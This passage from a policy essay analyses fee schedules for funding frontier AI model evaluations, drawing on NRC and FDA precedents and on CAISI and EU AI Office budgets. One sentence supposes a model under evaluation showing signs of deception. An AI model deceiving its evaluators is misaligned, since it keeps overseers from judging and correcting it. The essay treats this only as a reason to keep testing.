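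There is little other outside testing to make up for such a loss. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and found that 68 percent were internal. That leaves about two outside evaluations per report. Some of the outside evaluators had received money from the developers whose models they were testing.

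A fee would most discourage submissions that no law is likely to require, such as early checkpoints or shelved models like GPT-6.1 Astra. Some evaluators want outside testing to happen during training, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). But a developer would have little reason to pay millions of dollars for bad news about a model it might never sell, so evaluators that want to see such models should test them for free.

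The evaluator, by contrast, gains when an update is labeled a new model. An office funded by a fee of $2.5 million per new model could raise $10 million by deciding that four routine updates were new. Even an honest office might do this, because many updates are hard to classify and a budget shortfall would make the stricter reading more attractive. Congress could remove most of this incentive by fixing the office's total revenue in advance, as it does for drug fees, and could let someone outside the office settle disputes about which models are new.

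ARI's blueprint deals with the related problem of a private evaluator that wants to please its client. Developers' examination fees would pass through a fund that the regulator runs, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer. With five developers of equal size, an evaluator that examined all of them would get 20 percent of its revenue from each, so the limit could not be very strict.

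### What an evaluation costs

Running a model through automated tests is cheap compared with a drug fee. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. The project compares AI agents on tasks such as coding and web browsing. PaperBench, one of the most expensive single benchmarks, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers and costs about $9,500 per run.

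One run isn't enough for a safety decision, though. On a test of customer-service agents, performance could fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when measured by consistency over eight runs. Repeating the nine-benchmark comparison eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. Evaluators can shorten fixed lists of questions by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but the best savings for agent tests are a factor of 2 to 3.5.

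Even with the repeats, $4.6 million would pay for that set of tests about 130 times. But the tests mostly measure usefulness, and dangerous abilities cost more to study. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test, in which a model would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He said that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it, and some of the flaws would lose their value as software makers found and fixed them.

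Budgets give another rough estimate of the cost per model. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's funding at $11 million and the administration's request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. If CAISI assessed 20 models a year and did nothing else, each would cost $550,000. The actual cost could be lower, because CAISI also does research and works on standards, or higher, because other agencies and the developers contribute staff and computing power that don't appear in its budget. At the drug rate of $4.6 million, three fees would exceed CAISI's current funding. Charging that rate for each of the 37 models that the three largest developers released in 2026 would raise $170 million, about 15 times CAISI's current funding.

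The European Commission's AI Office offered contractors €9.08 million in six lots to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the weapons work as a three-year project, which comes to about €600,000 a year. The contractors will hold workshops, model how harm could happen and build tests, and most of that work is the same however many models the office then examines.

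Staff also cost more than computing power. Epoch AI is a research group that runs a widely used set of benchmarks, and its *Funders* lists $600,000 received for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support in October. The larger grant pays for much besides evaluations and may last several years, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the Institute for Security and Technology also expected experts to be CAISI's main expense.

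These figures suggest that an evaluator has high fixed costs and fairly low costs for each extra model. If the fixed costs are *K*, each evaluation adds *m*, and there are *N* evaluations a year, the average cost is

*K*/*N* + *m*.

Suppose *K* is $20 million and *m* is $500,000. The average cost per model is $2.5 million with ten models and $1 million with 40. A per-release fee set at the average would charge $1 million for a 41st model that costs the office only $500,000 to examine, which would discourage the developer from submitting it even though the public would benefit. A better schedule would charge close to *m* for each submission and recover *K* some other way, such as through an annual fee or an appropriation.

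### Hourly billing for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, charges by the hour for reviews. An AI developer billed this way would pay for the time spent evaluating its model, so a bug fix would be cheap to submit whatever the developer called it. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate at $337 an hour, or $154 for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

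The NRC calculates the standard rate by dividing $788.9 million of costs by the 2.34 million hours that its staff will spend directly on regulatory work. Less than half of the money goes to those staff's salaries and benefits, and the rest pays for support and administration. The rate rose from $318 mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer people doing direct work. An AI evaluator that lost staff to the companies it examined would also have to spread its overhead across fewer hours and charge more for each.

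The NRC gets most of its fee income from annual fees rather than hourly bills. In fiscal 2026, it expected to collect $630.6 million in annual fees, including $5.6 million from each operating power reactor, and $188.2 million in fees for specific services. The annual fees' share, 77 percent, is close to the 80 percent that the law requires for drugs, although the NRC and the FDA oversee different industries and price their reviews differently.

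An open-ended hourly bill is hard for an applicant to budget for. Following an executive order from May 2025, the NRC set maximum charges for applications it accepts from October 1, 2026. At the standard rate, it can charge up to $33.6 million to certify a new reactor design, or up to $16.8 million if the design builds on one it has already approved. For an operating reactor, the limit is $59,000 for adopting one kind of standard change to its technical rules and $2.8 million for a large power increase combined with related changes.

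The NRC also set fee limits for some bundles. The limit for a moderate power increase is $774,000 alone and $1.1 million with related changes. An AI evaluator could likewise set a price for a new model submitted with a new tool, so that combining them saves the developer money only where the testing overlaps.

If a review goes over the limit through no fault of the applicant, the NRC can't bill the excess to the applicant or to other companies. Some commenters worried that staff would avoid work that might exceed a limit, and that applicants would have a reason to respond slowly. The NRC disagreed, arguing that limits would lead its staff to find important safety issues early. The limits are too new for anyone to know who was right.

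The commenters' worry is more serious for AI. Reactor reviewers can use decades of past reviews to estimate how long the next one will take, whereas an evaluator may need far more time because a model has done something unexpected. If an evaluator finds signs of deception with ten paid hours left, whether anyone investigates should not depend on the limit. Congress could let the evaluator continue at public expense, or raise the limit when early results cross a danger threshold.

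### Twelve changes under five schedules

Suppose five identical developers together fund a $60 million evaluation office, so each developer's share is $12 million. In an ordinary year, each makes twelve changes: one new base model, five substantial upgrades and six minor fixes. Each of the following schedules would collect $12 million per developer in such a year.

- **Flat fee:** every change costs $1 million.
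- **Graded fees:** the new base model costs $5.4 million, each upgrade $1.2 million and each fix $100,000.
- **Family fee:** the developer pays $10 million for the base model and submits a plan for later changes. Ten of the other eleven changes follow the plan and cost nothing. The remaining one, a tool for operating computers, costs $2 million.
- **Annual fee plus submission fee:** the developer pays $9.6 million a year and $200,000 for each change.
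- **Hourly billing:** the office charges $500 an hour, more than the NRC because it has to compete with AI companies for staff. The base model takes 10,800 hours, each upgrade 2,400 and each fix 200.

Hourly billing produces the same bill as graded fees in an ordinary year, because the graded fees match the usual amount of work. The schedules differ when the year is unusual or the developer disputes a label.

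| Schedule | Developer's bill in a year without a new base model | Typical yearly swing in the office's income | Largest saving from relabeling one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $11.0 million | 13% | $1 million |
| Graded fees | $6.6 million | 22% | $4.2 million |
| Family fee | $2.0 million | 38% | $10 million |
| Annual fee plus submission fee | $11.8 million | 3% | $0.2 million |
| Hourly billing | $6.6 million | At least 22% | None, if the testing stays the same |

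The swing assumes that changes arrive independently, as in the earlier calculation for drug applications. When fees differ in size, the swing is the square root of the sum of *n* × *f*², where *n* is the expected number of changes of each type and *f* is the fee for that type. For graded fees across all five developers, in millions of dollars, that is

√(5 × 5.4² + 25 × 1.2² + 30 × 0.1²) = 13.5,

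or 22 percent of the office's $60 million. A few expensive events cause most of the variation, which is why family fees do worst. Hourly income would vary at least as much as graded fees, because the hours per change would vary too.

A flat fee looks reasonably steady, but the developer would pay $6 million for six fixes that take $600,000 of work to evaluate. It could save $5 million by combining the fixes into one release, and customers would wait longer for all of them. Graded fees remove that problem, but the developer and the office would argue over which class a model belongs in. The developer would save $4.2 million by calling the new base model an upgrade, and it knows much more than the office about how the model was trained.

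The family fee encourages developers to keep a family going as long as possible. A developer could train a new base model, sell it as the next version in an old family and save $10 million. The effects of changes to a general-purpose model are also hard to predict, so this schedule would work best for narrow variants, such as a customer-service model that the developer updates every month in the same way.

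Hourly billing gives a developer no reason to argue about whether its model is a base model or an upgrade, provided the office decides how much testing to do after looking at the model. If the office goes by the label instead, the developer again has a reason to call a base model an upgrade, since being billed for an upgrade's 2,400 hours would save it $4.2 million. Hourly billing also gives the office some incentive to work slowly, and a small developer can't predict its bill.

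The combined annual and submission fee does best on both income and relabeling. A developer would save $200,000 by disguising a change, which is too little to justify much effort or legal risk, but the charge still discourages it from submitting dozens of trivial versions. Hourly billing could supplement this fee for the rare submission that takes far more work than usual. No schedule protects the office if one of the five developers merges or leaves the market.

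The main drawback is that a company with one model would pay $9.8 million, while a company with twelve changes would pay $12 million. An equal annual charge is simple for five similar developers but unfair if one is much smaller. Congress could instead base the charge on each developer's revenue or computing power.

Even the best schedule would leave the large developer with a strong reason to call its releases minor, if that let it skip a wait costing $100 million a month. A two-day screening test for every change would reduce that cost to about $7 million a month for changes that passed, and what the developer called a release would no longer determine how soon customers got it. Such a test is compatible with OpenAI's blueprint, which, as the Institute for Security and Technology reproduces it, calls for clear thresholds for re-evaluating later versions and a process that doesn't discourage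 developers from releasing models in small steps.

### Waivers for small, academic and open-weight developers

In the timing model, a $4.6 million fee cuts a small company's releases by more than a quarter and a large company's by about 4 percent, which is a reason to help small developers. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that audit and evaluation requirements could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to become a frontier developer. An annual fee makes this worse, because a new company with a single model would owe almost as much as OpenAI. Waiving the fee for a company's first submission, as the FDA does for small businesses, would let a new company earn revenue before it had to pay.

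But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so developers whose fees are waived should still have their models evaluated. If one of the five developers in the example paid nothing, the other four would each owe $15 million instead of $12 million to make up the difference. The NRC avoids shifting such costs onto other companies by excluding them from the amount it must recover through fees, so taxpayers cover them. It excludes $10.4 million of relief for small entities and $13.7 million of exemptions for nonprofit educational institutions, which together come to about 2.5 percent of its budget.

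A high threshold for coverage can do much to prevent a fee from keeping developers out of the market. ARI's blueprint applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A $4.6 million fee would add less than 5 percent to that spending, so a covered company could rarely claim that the fee kept it out of the market. The first annual charge might still come before the company had much revenue, so Congress could phase the charge in over two or three years.

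Universities seldom train models on that scale, so exempting them would cost little. They are more likely to submit an experimental training method or a modified version of someone else's model, and an evaluator could learn from seeing these early. But a company could exploit the exemption by giving a university a nominal role in training a commercial model and submitting it through the university for free. Limiting the exemption to models that no company has the right to sell would prevent most of this.

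Open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, have a reasonable argument against a fee. Much of the benefit of an open model goes to people who never pay the developer, so *v*, the developer's own gain, can be small even when the model is useful to millions. A fee would then discourage releases that the public values. Independent researchers can also test the model after its release without asking permission, which saves the evaluator some work.

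The argument against a waiver is that an open model needs more testing before release, because the developer can't withdraw it or keep its safeguards in place afterward. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that requirements to report safety incidents don't work well for open models, since the developer can't see how people use them. Some open-weight developers are large, profitable companies that publish models for commercial reasons. A waiver for all open models would subsidize those companies along with small nonprofits, so basing the waiver on the developer's resources makes more sense.

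The developers of some of the models that the government most wants to examine will never pay a fee. Gates and Szakal say that CAISI's requested budget would support analysis of frontier Chinese models, among other tasks. Anyone can download many of those models, and their developers have no need to submit them to an American evaluator. Testing them costs as much as testing a domestic model, and the money has to come from appropriations or from American developers that did not build them.
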